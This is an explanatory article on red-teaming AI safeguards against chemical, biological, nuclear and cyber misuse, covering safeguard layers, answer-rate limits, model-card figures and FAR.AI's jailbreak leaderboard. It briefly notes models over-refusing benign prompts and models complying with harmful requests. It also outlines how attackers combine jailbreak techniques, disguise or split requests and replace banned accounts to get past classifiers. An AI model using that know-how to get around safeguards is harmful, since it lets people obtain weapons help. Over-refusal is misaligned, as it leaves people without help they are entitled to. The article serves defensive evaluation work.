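# Adversarial testing of safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber misuse of AI

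## What it means to test the safeguards and not the model

Adversarial testing of AI safeguards means attacking an AI system, with permission, to find out how hard it is to get harmful help from it. The people or programs that carry out the attack are called a red team. A safeguard is any measure that stops or deters users from getting such help: training that leads the model to refuse, separate models that block dangerous requests and answers, account bans, and rules about who may use the most sensitive functions. The harms at issue are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic attack their own products before release and bring in outsiders to do the same. Governments also take part, including Britain's through its AI Security Institute (AISI), which was set up in 2023 and often gets access to models before the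 public does.

A safeguard evaluation measures what an attacker can get out of the released product. A capability evaluation measures what the model itself can do, usually with the safeguards removed or switched off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses capability tests to judge whether safeguards are necessary and red teaming to judge whether they are sufficient. The company picks tasks that represent dangerous uses and sets a score at which misuse becomes possible. If a model scores below that threshold, the company can argue that the model needs no safeguards against that misuse. If it scores higher, the case for release relies on the safeguards, whose strength the capability score does not measure.

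In a December 2026 test, AISI switched off the cyber safeguards on three OpenAI models and had them attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra reached the goal in every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Safeguards therefore matter a great deal for the two Astra models but hardly matter on this task for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not do it even without them. The test did not measure how hard those safeguards would be to get past, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment.

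GPT-5.6 Sol looks quite different on easier work. On CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, it scored 83.6% with no blocking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), while the best attack that OpenAI's automated search had found scored 0% against the full system after the company's fixes. So the same model is harmless without safeguards on one task, and capable but guarded on another. (Guarded against that one attack, at any rate, which OpenAI had already studied.)

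Some weak models also have almost no protection, and their successors are more capable. For example, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, the learned numbers that make it up, and run it at home. In late 2023 this mattered little for hacking, because the models AISI tested completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks. By 2026 open models trailed the leading closed ones by only about seven months on a simulated 32-step network attack, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

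Safeguards need testing even on the most capable models, which might be better at noticing manipulation but seem to be only slightly more robust to attack. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, with how well the models withstood attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, AISI's Xander Davies described a slight upward trend but attributed the large gains to targeted investment by companies.

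Neither kind of test measures uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the AI system than with the other tools available. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group. AISI used one for a single task and found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red teams for seldom making similar comparisons. Without one, a successful attack on a safeguard does not show how much more harm people could do as a result.

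### The layers a request meets

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by purpose. Access safeguards keep dangerous users out, system safeguards stop users with access from getting the system to behave harmfully, and maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards effective over time. Products differ in which safeguards they have and how they combine them, but a request to a well-defended system reaches them roughly in the order below.

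The first layer is access rules. A developer may require proof of identity, restrict access from certain countries, or reserve the riskiest functions for vetted laboratories and security firms. This layer fails when the wrong person gains access through a valid account, for example by passing the vetting under a false identity or stealing a researcher's login. It can also fail because the developer offers a less protected way to use the model. AISI mentions services that let customers train the model further and interfaces that lack some of the usual safeguard components.

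Next the request meets an input classifier, a separate model that reads it and flags or blocks harmful content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of a filter that must allow recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas. When the filter fails, a harmful request goes through unflagged. One reason this happens is that the filter is often a weaker model than the one it protects, and may not follow a conversation that the stronger model can.

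The request then reaches the main model, whose refusal training should lead it to decline. This layer fails if the model answers. Developers can measure this layer alone by running forbidden requests with every classifier switched off. The resulting answer rate, the share of forbidden requests that get an answer, measures only the model's own refusals and may be much higher than the rate customers would see with the classifiers on.

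Some systems monitor a model's internal activity while it writes an answer, looking for patterns that tend to come before harmful content. OpenAI added classifiers that do this to two of its GPT-5.6 models. When a classifier detects such a pattern, the system pauses the text until a further check decides whether it is harmful. This safeguard fails if a harmful answer produces no pattern that the classifier recognises. The patterns differ between models, so a developer has to train a new classifier for each model, and a classifier's success on last year's model is no evidence that a new one will work on this year's.

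An output classifier checks the model's answer, so it can catch harmful answers to requests that the input filter passed because they looked harmless. If it and the other layers all fail, the attacker receives harmful text.

In account-level enforcement, automated systems and sometimes human reviewers look across conversations for people who keep triggering the classifiers or whose requests escalate over time. The developer can then restrict or ban their accounts. Failures may take weeks to show. The developer may fail to connect a series of conversations that each looked tolerable, or may ban the attacker only after he has obtained what he wanted. Enforcement can also penalize the wrong person, particularly where many end users reach the model through one business customer's account.

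The final layer is patching, which begins only after somebody has got past the other safeguards. A user or tester reports the bypass, and the developer reproduces it, fixes it and tests again. This can fail if the fix is slow, or if it fits the reported wording so closely that a slightly different version of the attack still works. Open-weight models lack this layer because the developer cannot patch a copy on somebody else's machine. Tests often leave patching out too. Anthropic, for example, did not change its classifiers while people were attacking them in its public demonstration of February 2025, which gave the attackers an easier target than a live product would.

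The protection that several imperfect layers give together depends on how much their failures overlap. Suppose two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, both fail on only 0.25% of harmful requests (0.05 × 0.05). If they miss the same requests, both fail on 5%, and the second layer adds nothing. Attackers search for requests that both layers miss, so the failure rate under attack can be far higher than 0.25%. OpenAI says it trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Overlap also makes it hard to combine results from tests of single layers. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* acknowledges that testing everything at once is often impractical, and describes how to test components separately and combine the results. Combining them requires an assumption about how much the failures overlap.

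### Jailbreaks, and what the attacker knows

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a system to give help its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks that people post online show only one bad answer. Testers worry more about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain without being redesigned for each one. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that an attacker can use to get harmful, accurate information consistently.

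Testers don't agree on what makes a jailbreak "universal". Anthropic required detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. OpenAI first checked that an attack produced violating output on several examples, then tried it on longer tasks. AISI looks for answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, because a jailbreak can get a model to answer but make its answers worse. Testers usually compare the jailbroken system with a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. The closer the system's performance is to that model's, the more complete the jailbreak. So "no universal jailbreak found" can be true under one definition and false under another, even for the same attacks on the same system.

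Attacks also differ in whether they change during the test. Testers prepare a fixed attack beforehand and run it unchanged, often as part of a set of thousands. Anthropic, for instance, ran 10,000 synthetic prompts, and the success rate fell from 86% without its classifiers to 4.4% with them. Testers can easily rerun such a set to compare versions of a system, but a real attacker does not stop after a fixed set of prompts. In an adaptive attack, the red team sees what gets blocked, changes its approach and tries again. The result is usually the number of hours or the amount of money or computing power the attack took, rather than a percentage.

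AISI's experts tested two systems released six months apart. They broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while the later one took them more than 7 hours and a new attack. A fixed set of public attacks would have caught the first weakness but might well have missed the second. Davies calls hours of expert time "a pretty rough metric", which seems fair for a comparison of two systems by one team, but it does show that both systems broke.

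The results of a red-team test depend as much on what the testers know as on what they try. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and see the responses, as a customer would. Grey-box access adds some inside information that an ordinary attacker lacks, such as the wording of the policy or the label that a classifier gave each message. White-box access includes the model's internals, such as its weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the safeguards a developer runs at deployment are then largely absent.

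Testers are given information that criminals will not have because a test lasts weeks, while a product is on sale for months to far more people than any red team employs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) therefore proposes that red teamers get at least the access and information that a novice attacker would have, along with other AI models, crowd-workers and a cash budget. They may also choose the easiest requests from a set, whereas a real attacker would need particular ones in a particular order. Each of these concessions makes the measured effort smaller than a real novice would need. So a break with grey-box access does not prove that an outsider could do the same, but a system that holds under those conditions has passed a harder test than one that held against testers without that access.

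### The filter that blocks everything

An attack result means little without the rate of over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests. A safeguard that refuses every request would withstand any jailbreak, but nobody would use the product behind it. Anthropic met a milder version of this problem with the first prototype of its classifiers. The prototype withstood two months of attacks by invited outsiders, who could earn a bounty, but it refused too many harmless queries to be practical.

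The share of harmless requests that a filter wrongly blocks needs to be very small, because nearly all traffic is harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 0.4% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and about 4,000 harmless ones. A developer that banned accounts after a single flag would ban about forty harmless users, such as chemistry students and network administrators, for every harmful one.

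Strictness and usefulness do pull against each other, though less rigidly than the thought experiment suggests. OpenAI scores its models' own biology refusals, without monitors, on two sets of prompts:

| Model | Safe response to severe misuse prompts | No refusal of benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |

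GPT-5.4 had the best safety score but refused three in ten benign prompts. GPT-5.5 was almost as safe and refused far fewer of them, so it seems to be better at telling harmful prompts from benign ones, not just less strict. With GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two error rates, for unsafe answers and for refusals of benign prompts, rose and the other fell. Someone who saw only the safety scores would rank GPT-5.4 first without knowing how many benign prompts it refused.

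### Why each domain needs its own test

OpenAI assumes that a person trying to make a biological or chemical weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across many steps. If so, one leaked answer is tolerable, and frequent refusals or a ban partway through help substantially to prevent misuse. A suitable test uses a series of detailed technical questions, and an expert in the field has to judge whether the answers would help, because a fluent but wrong answer doesn't help the attacker. The assumption may become less reliable as models improve. AISI reports that models can write a detailed laboratory protocol, fitted to the reader's level of knowledge, within seconds, so a single answer can now give an attacker more help than before.

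In cyber misuse, by contrast, the attacker wants an agent, a model that uses tools and works on its own, and serious work takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If every turn needs its own jailbreak, the attack becomes slow and expensive and the agent performs worse. Testers therefore need to look for a jailbreak that holds for the whole run. They have to let the agent work through long tasks and count how many it finishes, because a list of forbidden questions would almost entirely miss such a jailbreak.

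The harder problem in cyber is that attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A security team looking for a flaw in its own software makes much the same request as an attacker would. AISI observes that categories of misuse with fewer benign applications may be easier to defend against, since a developer can block more requests without hurting legitimate users. OpenAI's results are consistent with this. On deliberately difficult test sets, its monitors caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases, though the gap may partly reflect differences between the sets. Who is asking therefore matters more in cyber, which makes the access rules more important. Because domains differ in this way, a good result in one does not carry over to others. Davies describes a model that took his team about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other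 kinds of harmful request.

There is little public evidence about safeguards against radiological and nuclear misuse. In October 2024, AISI said its misuse testing focused on chemical and biological capabilities and cyber offence. OpenAI's account of its GPT-5.6 safeguards covers the same areas. Anthropic built its prototype classifiers to block all four CBRN categories, but its later public demonstration covered only chemical weapons. A published claim about "CBRN safeguards" may therefore rest mostly on biology and chemistry, and readers should check which questions the testers asked before applying it to radiological or nuclear misuse.

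## xAI's limit on the answer rate, and what such a number can show

A simple way to judge safeguards is to set a limit on the answer rate. In its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework*, xAI, the developer of Grok, said it would accept deployment if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries (xAI, 2025). The queries came from an internal set of benign and restricted queries on biology and chemistry that xAI had built with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

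The framework lists the points at which xAI wants to stop a would-be weapon maker: planning, evading supply controls, obtaining pathogens or chemical precursors, learning how to alter traits such as transmissibility, and certain laboratory methods. Filters scan conversations for these topics and return a brief refusal when they detect one. xAI allows exceptions for vetted users and for information that is easy to find online. The limit did not extend to other domains. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on the model's ordinary refusals because outside assessments had rated its models as less capable than a human professional. It judged the nuclear and radiological risk acceptable, partly because governments strictly control the materials.

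xAI (2025) kept the 1-in-20 limit when it reissued the document in December as its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) dropped the limit without setting another number. The company now reviews "risk tiers" for each kind of risk, adds a safety margin and makes an overall judgment, but it does not give the tiers' values. The new version improves on the old one in cyber, because xAI now treats cyber misuse as a core risk and commits to testing for it with both public and non-public jailbreaks.

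*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post by AI Lab Watch, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety practices, pointed out that xAI did not specify whether the old limit of 1 in 20 applied with or without jailbreaks. The same model can pass easily under one reading and fail badly under the other.

### What the model cards report

xAI publishes answer rates in its model cards, the documents that describe a model and its tests. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) explains how the company built the main test. It wrote harmful queries that showed clear intent to commit crimes against people, property or society, and translated them into several languages, for a total of thousands of queries in six languages. A second model graded whether Grok refused. xAI then ran the same queries again with jailbreaks inserted, either in the user's message or in the system message, which holds the standing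 instructions that the operator of a service gives the model.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports an answer rate of 0% on plain requests. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from two months later, reports 7% for the version that reasons before it answers and 5% for the one that doesn't. Those rates fell to 2% and 0% with jailbreaks added. For the next model, the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports 0% on plain requests, 1% to 2% with a jailbreak in the user's message and 0% with one in the system message.

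Grok 4.1's 7% answer rate did not breach the 1-in-20 limit, because the limit applied to restricted biology and chemistry and this test covers crime in general. xAI also ran this test on the underlying model and tested its input filter separately, so 7% is not the rate customers would have seen on a filtered topic.

Oddly, jailbreaks lowered Grok 4.1's answer rate, from 7% when the requests were made plainly to 2%. The attacks were probably recognisable, which gave the model another reason to refuse. xAI found with Grok 4 Fast that warning the model about jailbreaks greatly reduced their success. But an attacker can still ask plainly, so his success rate is at least 7%, and a set of attacks that does worse than no attack gives little idea of what a good one would do.

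The rate also depends on the kind of task. Grok 4.20 answered 0% of plain harmful requests in chat, but its violation rate was 30% on AgentHarm, a public test of whether a model will carry out harmful tasks using tools.

The most detailed figures are in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August 2026. They show the share of requests with which each model complied:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
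|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests, from overt to well hidden | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Standard jailbreaks, published and found in-house | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT, a public set of forbidden requests | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Long-horizon jailbreaks, spread over many turns | not reported | 1.0% |
| HackerBench, harmful and dual-use cyber requests | 7.8% | 6.9% |

Grok 4.6 did much better than Grok 4.5 on the standard jailbreaks but worse on StrongREJECT, so whether it is more robust depends on the test. FAR.AI, a research organisation, has run its own attacks on Grok 4.5, which provides a check on that model from outside xAI.

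xAI says it ran the jailbreak tests against Grok 4.6's production safeguards. However, it also says that the input and topic filters run only on "some deployment surfaces", and does not list which. A customer therefore can't tell whether the 0.04% describes the product he is using. Nor does xAI give the number of requests or attacks behind these rates. Some of it can be worked out. If at least one standard jailbreak succeeded, a simple share that rounds to 0.04% requires more than 2,200 attempts. That could mean thousands of different attacks, or a few dozen attacks tried on a hundred requests each.

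In September 2026 the company released Grok 4.7. According to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026), the company said the model had set records on HackerBench and on a biology test by the software company LatchBio. The HackerBench record means less than the biology one because HackerBench is xAI's own test.

### An attacker does not ask plainly

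An answer rate measured on plain requests shows how often a model helps people who state a criminal purpose and give up if refused. It reflects misuse by careless users and can reveal models with little or no refusal training. It does not measure how the model responds to serious attackers, who hide their purpose, split the work into harmless-looking pieces, or look up a jailbreak that someone else has posted.

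Grok 4.6's results in biology show how much disguising a harmful request can affect refusals. The model refused 100% of the dangerous biology and chemistry queries in xAI's internal test sets. LatchBio gave it biological research tasks whose harmful purpose was disguised, mixed with routine ones. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the disguised tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. It was the only model in the test to score above 50% on both. It still accepted about four in ten disguised tasks, though it may not have given dangerous help on all of them, since a model can accept a task and do it badly.

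LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* adds that the refusals came mainly from the model itself, not from input classifiers. This fits the kind of test, because a filter that looks for restricted topics will tend to miss a task rewritten to avoid them. Any remaining protection has to come from the model working out what the task is for.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, included an attack in its measurement from the start. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published in September 2025, it used a common jailbreaking technique to send overtly malicious requests to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and to American reference models. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the company's models in the evaluation, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

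The 94% figure is more informative than the 8% figure. It shows that a widely circulated technique defeats the DeepSeek model's refusals almost every time, and further testing could not overturn that finding. DeepSeek also cannot patch the weakness, because its models are open-weight. The same technique mostly fails on the American models, but their developers had very likely seen it before and trained against it, so an attack designed for those models might succeed far more often.

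Comparing the 8% with Grok's rates would also not show that Grok is safer, because the requests and the attacks were different. CAISI's comparison is useful because it put the same question to several developers' models, whereas xAI's figures cover only its own models on its own test.

### Sample size, retries and the worst case

Showing that a model meets a limit of 1 in 20 takes dozens of queries, even if the model refuses them all. If the true answer rate is exactly 5%, the chance that the model refuses all of *n* independent queries is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 queries and 4.8% for 59. A tester who sees no answers therefore needs 59 queries to claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is under 5%. If the model answers one query, the tester needs 93. Stricter claims require many more queries. With no answers, it takes 299 to support a rate under 1% and 2,995 to support one under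 0.1%.

Even a measured rate below the limit may not show that a model meets it. If a model answers 4 of 100 queries, the developer can say that it passed with a measured rate of 4%, but the data are compatible with a true rate of about 9%. It is unclear from xAI's wording whether only the measured rate had to be below the limit or the tester had to show with confidence that the true rate was.

This is why the missing counts in the Grok 4.6 card matter. Grok 4.6 had a perfect score in chemistry, while Grok 4.5 scored 96.7%, which is what a model gets if it misses one query in 30. The set may well be much larger, but if it contains only 30 dangerous queries, a perfect score is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 9.5%.

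The calculation also assumes that the queries are independent, which translations of the same question are not. Ten questions in six languages make 60 queries, which would be just enough to support the 5% claim if they were independent. But if the model treats a question in much the same way in every language, the tester has closer to ten observations, and ten refusals out of ten are compatible with a true answer rate as high as 26%. The same problem arises when one question is reworded many times.

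An attacker may be able to try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after 14 attempts and 95% after 59. The same calculation gives 59 as the number of refusals that would satisfy a tester. A person could make 59 attempts in an afternoon, and a script could make them in a few minutes.

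Real attempts are not independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of getting an answer. If the model always answers the same 5% of questions and never answers the rest, repeating a refused question will never work. But an attacker also learns from each refusal, so later attempts should do better than the first.

Account bans affect this calculation more than anything else here. If a developer bans an account after three refused requests, the attacker's chance of getting an answer before the ban falls to about 14%, at least until they open another account. Someone who needs ten particular answers, with a 5% chance of success per request, has to send about 200 requests on average. The system refuses roughly 190 of them, which gives a developer who is monitoring accounts a lot of evidence. So a 5% answer rate may be tolerable in a product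 with good account monitoring and close to useless in one without it, and we can't tell from the rate alone which kind of product we have.

The most serious problem is that an answer rate is an average, so it can be the same for a system that one attack always defeats and a system that no attack defeats reliably. Suppose a tester tries 100 attacks on a large set of forbidden requests, and one always works while the other 99 never do. The mean answer rate is 1%, well within a 1-in-20 limit, but anyone who finds the working attack, or reads about it on a forum, has a universal jailbreak. Suppose instead that each of the 100 attacks works 1% of the time, at random. The mean is again 1%, but no attack is reliable enough to be worth sharing.

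An average also depends on which attacks are in the test set. If the tester adds 900 attacks that never work, the first system's answer rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, but the system is as easy to break as before. This can happen without dishonesty, because old jailbreaks accumulate in a test set and the average falls as developers train against them.

Grok 4.6's 1.0% on long-horizon jailbreaks could come from either system. The 0.04% on standard jailbreaks is more informative. If xAI weighted every attack equally, an attack that always worked would have to be one of more than 2,200 for the average to be that low, so if the set was smaller than that, it contained no universal jailbreak. Publishing the success rate of the best single attack in each test would have shown whether either set contained one.

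### The case for a published limit, and for a better one

Still, a public limit is better than none. A company that publishes its limit before it has the results can't quietly choose one that its model happens to meet, and outsiders can compare what the company promised with what it did.

xAI's own framework provides an example. Besides the limit on restricted queries, it set one on honesty: a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Soon after publishing it, the company released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and wrote that the model's MASK results did not raise serious concerns because few people would use it as a general assistant. The LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the limit contained no such exception. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, then reported, citing company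 documents, that the release had violated the policy. Nobody could have made that case against a promise to use good judgment.

Such numbers may also become legally binding. Drew notes that a California law signed that autumn, SB 53, will require the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies. This gives cautious companies a reason not to publish precise limits, which are easier to enforce than general commitments. It is not known whether this influenced xAI's decision to drop its number.

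The misuse limit was harder to check than the honesty limit. The questions were internal, so outsiders could not rerun the test, and the LessWrong post criticized xAI for not saying whether it had met the limit. According to the Grok 4.6 card, the model scores below the framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge. The card refers readers to the framework for those thresholds, but since June 2026 the framework has contained no figures to compare the scores with.

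A fixed number is also useful for comparing model versions over time. A test that is easy to rerun can show within a day that a new version refuses less often than the last, and the rise from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 7% for Grok 4.1 may reflect such a change. These comparisons require the test to stay the same. xAI now updates its set of jailbreaks continuously, which keeps the attacks relevant but means that figures from successive model cards may not be comparable. A developer could keep one set unchanged for comparison and update a second set for finding weaknesses.

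To set a better limit, a developer would first have to specify who attacks and with what. "Fewer than 1 in 20" is meaningful only if the developer names the attacks or, better, specifies a budget of expert hours, money or computing power, and accounts, and states whether bans apply during the test. The limit should cover both the best attack found and the average over all attacks, because an attacker will use the best one.

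The answer rate also doesn't measure how harmful an answer is, because xAI's graders judge whether the model assisted or refused. A vague or wrong answer counts as much as an accurate protocol, and an answer about shoplifting could count as much as one about a nerve agent. A comparison with a helpful-only model would correct for this.

The limit also needs a matching measure of over-refusal. xAI's original question set included benign queries, but the limit applied only to the restricted ones. xAI describes LatchBio's score, which covers both, as the harmonic mean of the share of disguised tasks refused and the share of routine tasks completed, so a model scores zero if it refuses everything or refuses nothing.

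Putting these together, a developer might promise to hold back a model if outside experts with 200 hours and a stated budget find one attack that recovers more than a tenth of a helpful-only model's score on restricted tasks. It might also promise to hold the model back if the system blocks more than one benign biology question in a hundred. These numbers are illustrative, and choosing real ones would require an argument about how much harm each level allows. Such a test costs far more than rerunning a list of questions, so a developer would probably run it only before major releases and use a plain answer rate to catch mistakes in between.

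## FAR.AI's leaderboard: the same attacks on four models

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, ran the same attacks against the flagship models of four companies, including xAI, and published a ranking, the AI Security Leaderboard. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, report how many universal jailbreaks they found on each model:

| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
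|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,200 |

An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. More than three quarters of the expert-guided attacks were universal on Grok 4.5, and almost half were on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

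A model's compliance rate without jailbreaks hardly shows how vulnerable it is to attack. FAR.AI also sent every request to each model ten times with no jailbreak, and counted the model as complying if it gave a harmful answer even once. Grok 4.5 complied with 1 of the 144 requests in biology and chemistry, the two fields that xAI's old limit covered. That rate of 0.7% is well below the limit of 1 in 20. Yet random search found attacks that got the same model to comply with most of the chemistry requests.

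### How the test worked

FAR.AI first catalogued 67 jailbreak techniques. Most came from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and its staff devised a few themselves. They rewrote the public ones because companies tend to patch the exact wording of widely circulated prompts. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave said that most of the techniques fail on their own but work in combination.

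There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so FAR.AI took a sample. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from techniques that had worked well before. The red-teamer did not tailor these attacks to any model or domain. The two pools mostly exposed the same weak points. Their success rates across the domains of Grok and Gemini had a rank correlation of 0.93.

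The 360 requests, 72 per domain, form two equal sets. The first set, which outside experts reviewed, asks for technical details that have little legitimate use, without stating a purpose. The second is less technical but openly states a harmful aim. FAR.AI had a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write many of the requests.

Trying every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 prompts per model. FAR.AI instead tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it for that domain if it worked on fewer than four. It tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again with a 50% bar, and then on all 72 with the 75% bar. This saves a lot of money and loses few good attacks. If the grading is right, an attack that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage.

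Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how many harmful details from a prepared list it contained. An attack counted as a success only if the answer passed all three checks. Many models now respond to a dangerous request with only the harmless parts of an answer, such as safety advice, and a grader that checked only for a willing tone would count that as a success.

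Five members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 answers by hand. After a second review of the disagreements, the labels showed that the automatic grader had flagged 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. In biology the grader missed a third of real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that got a harmful answer to every biology request would score about 67% and fall short of the bar. They can't have been spread quite evenly, because ten expert-guided attacks cleared the bar in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The check is more reassuring about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because the labellers found no successes for the grader to miss among 200 randomly chosen answers from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

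Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure uplift. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution about one study in which jailbreaks cut a model's accuracy by up to 92% and a newer one from Anthropic that found almost no loss in recent models. FAR.AI had no helpful-only version of most of the models it tested, so it could not tell how much the jailbreaks degraded the answers.

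### The price of a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 are averages, equal to what FAR.AI spent on random attacks against each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that FAR.AI spent roughly $3,700 on these attacks against Grok 4.5 and $5,000 against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and sixty variations on one idea are not sixty separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who takes the attacks in random order, tries each on 8 requests, tests the promising ones on 103, and stops at the first that proves universal. The expected cost is roughly:

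price per request × requests per attack × attacks tried before one succeeds

A standard power calculation gives the figure of 103 requests. That many are needed to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of accepting the weaker attack and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger one. The last factor in the formula rises if the successful attacks share most of their techniques, because near-duplicates count for less than separate discoveries.

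Where the search found no successful attacks, the formula cannot estimate the cost, so the paper gives a lower bound. If a sample of attacks contains no success, one can be 95% confident that samples of that size contain fewer than three on average (−ln 0.05 ≈ 3). Putting three successes into the formula gives about $14,200. The bound is the same for all four models in every domain where the search found nothing, so it reflects how much FAR.AI searched and is weak evidence about any particular defence. It also applies only to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less.

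These figures cover only the API charges of an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They leave out the work of building the tools and the price of replacing banned accounts. Gleave thinks bans currently add little to an attacker's costs, because resellers sell new accounts cheaply.

The modelled costs for Grok and Gemini vary by domain. The table shows the costs alongside the share of requests without a jailbreak that each company's system blocked before the model wrote anything, averaged over the two sets of requests.

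| Domain | Grok 4.5: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% |
| Biological | none found | 82% | none found | 99% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% |

Both companies evidently have a working filter for biology but almost nothing similar in other domains, except for a partial chemistry filter at xAI. Gleave attributes this to developers starting with biology, where most of their voluntary commitments were, and to safeguards taking about a year to mature. He adds that harmful questions are easier to distinguish from legitimate ones in biology than in chemistry, where the knowledge needed to make a weapon overlaps heavily with ordinary industrial knowledge.

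Claude Fable 5's system blocked every plain request in all five domains. OpenAI's system blocked most of the biology and cyber requests but fewer than one in five of those in the other three domains, so GPT-5.6 Sol's own refusals, or checks on its answers, must have stopped the attacks there.

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that breaking Grok in its weakest domain, cyber, cost $24, which is again a simple average. By modelled cost, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which random search broke Grok. The paper's cost measures all rank the models in the same order, but they rank the domains differently. The post also wrongly claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. In the paper's results, no random attack was universal in biology.

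The leaderboard does not measure over-refusal, because all 360 requests are harmful. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system classified this as a biology question and switched him to Opus, another Claude model.

### The Minimal Standard

Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0. A model meets the standard if attackers cannot reliably get usable help with CBRN weapons, explosives or cyberattacks by using any known or easily found version of the catalogued attacks, alone or in combination. Developers may choose how to meet it, but Timm and colleagues recommend several independent layers, including monitors on the model's reasoning and training that stops users from overriding the developer's rules.

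FAR.AI calls the standard a floor because a model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the catalogue, while a model that fails has a weakness that competitors have already fixed with publicly described methods. The developer of a failing model therefore can't claim that the problem is unsolved.

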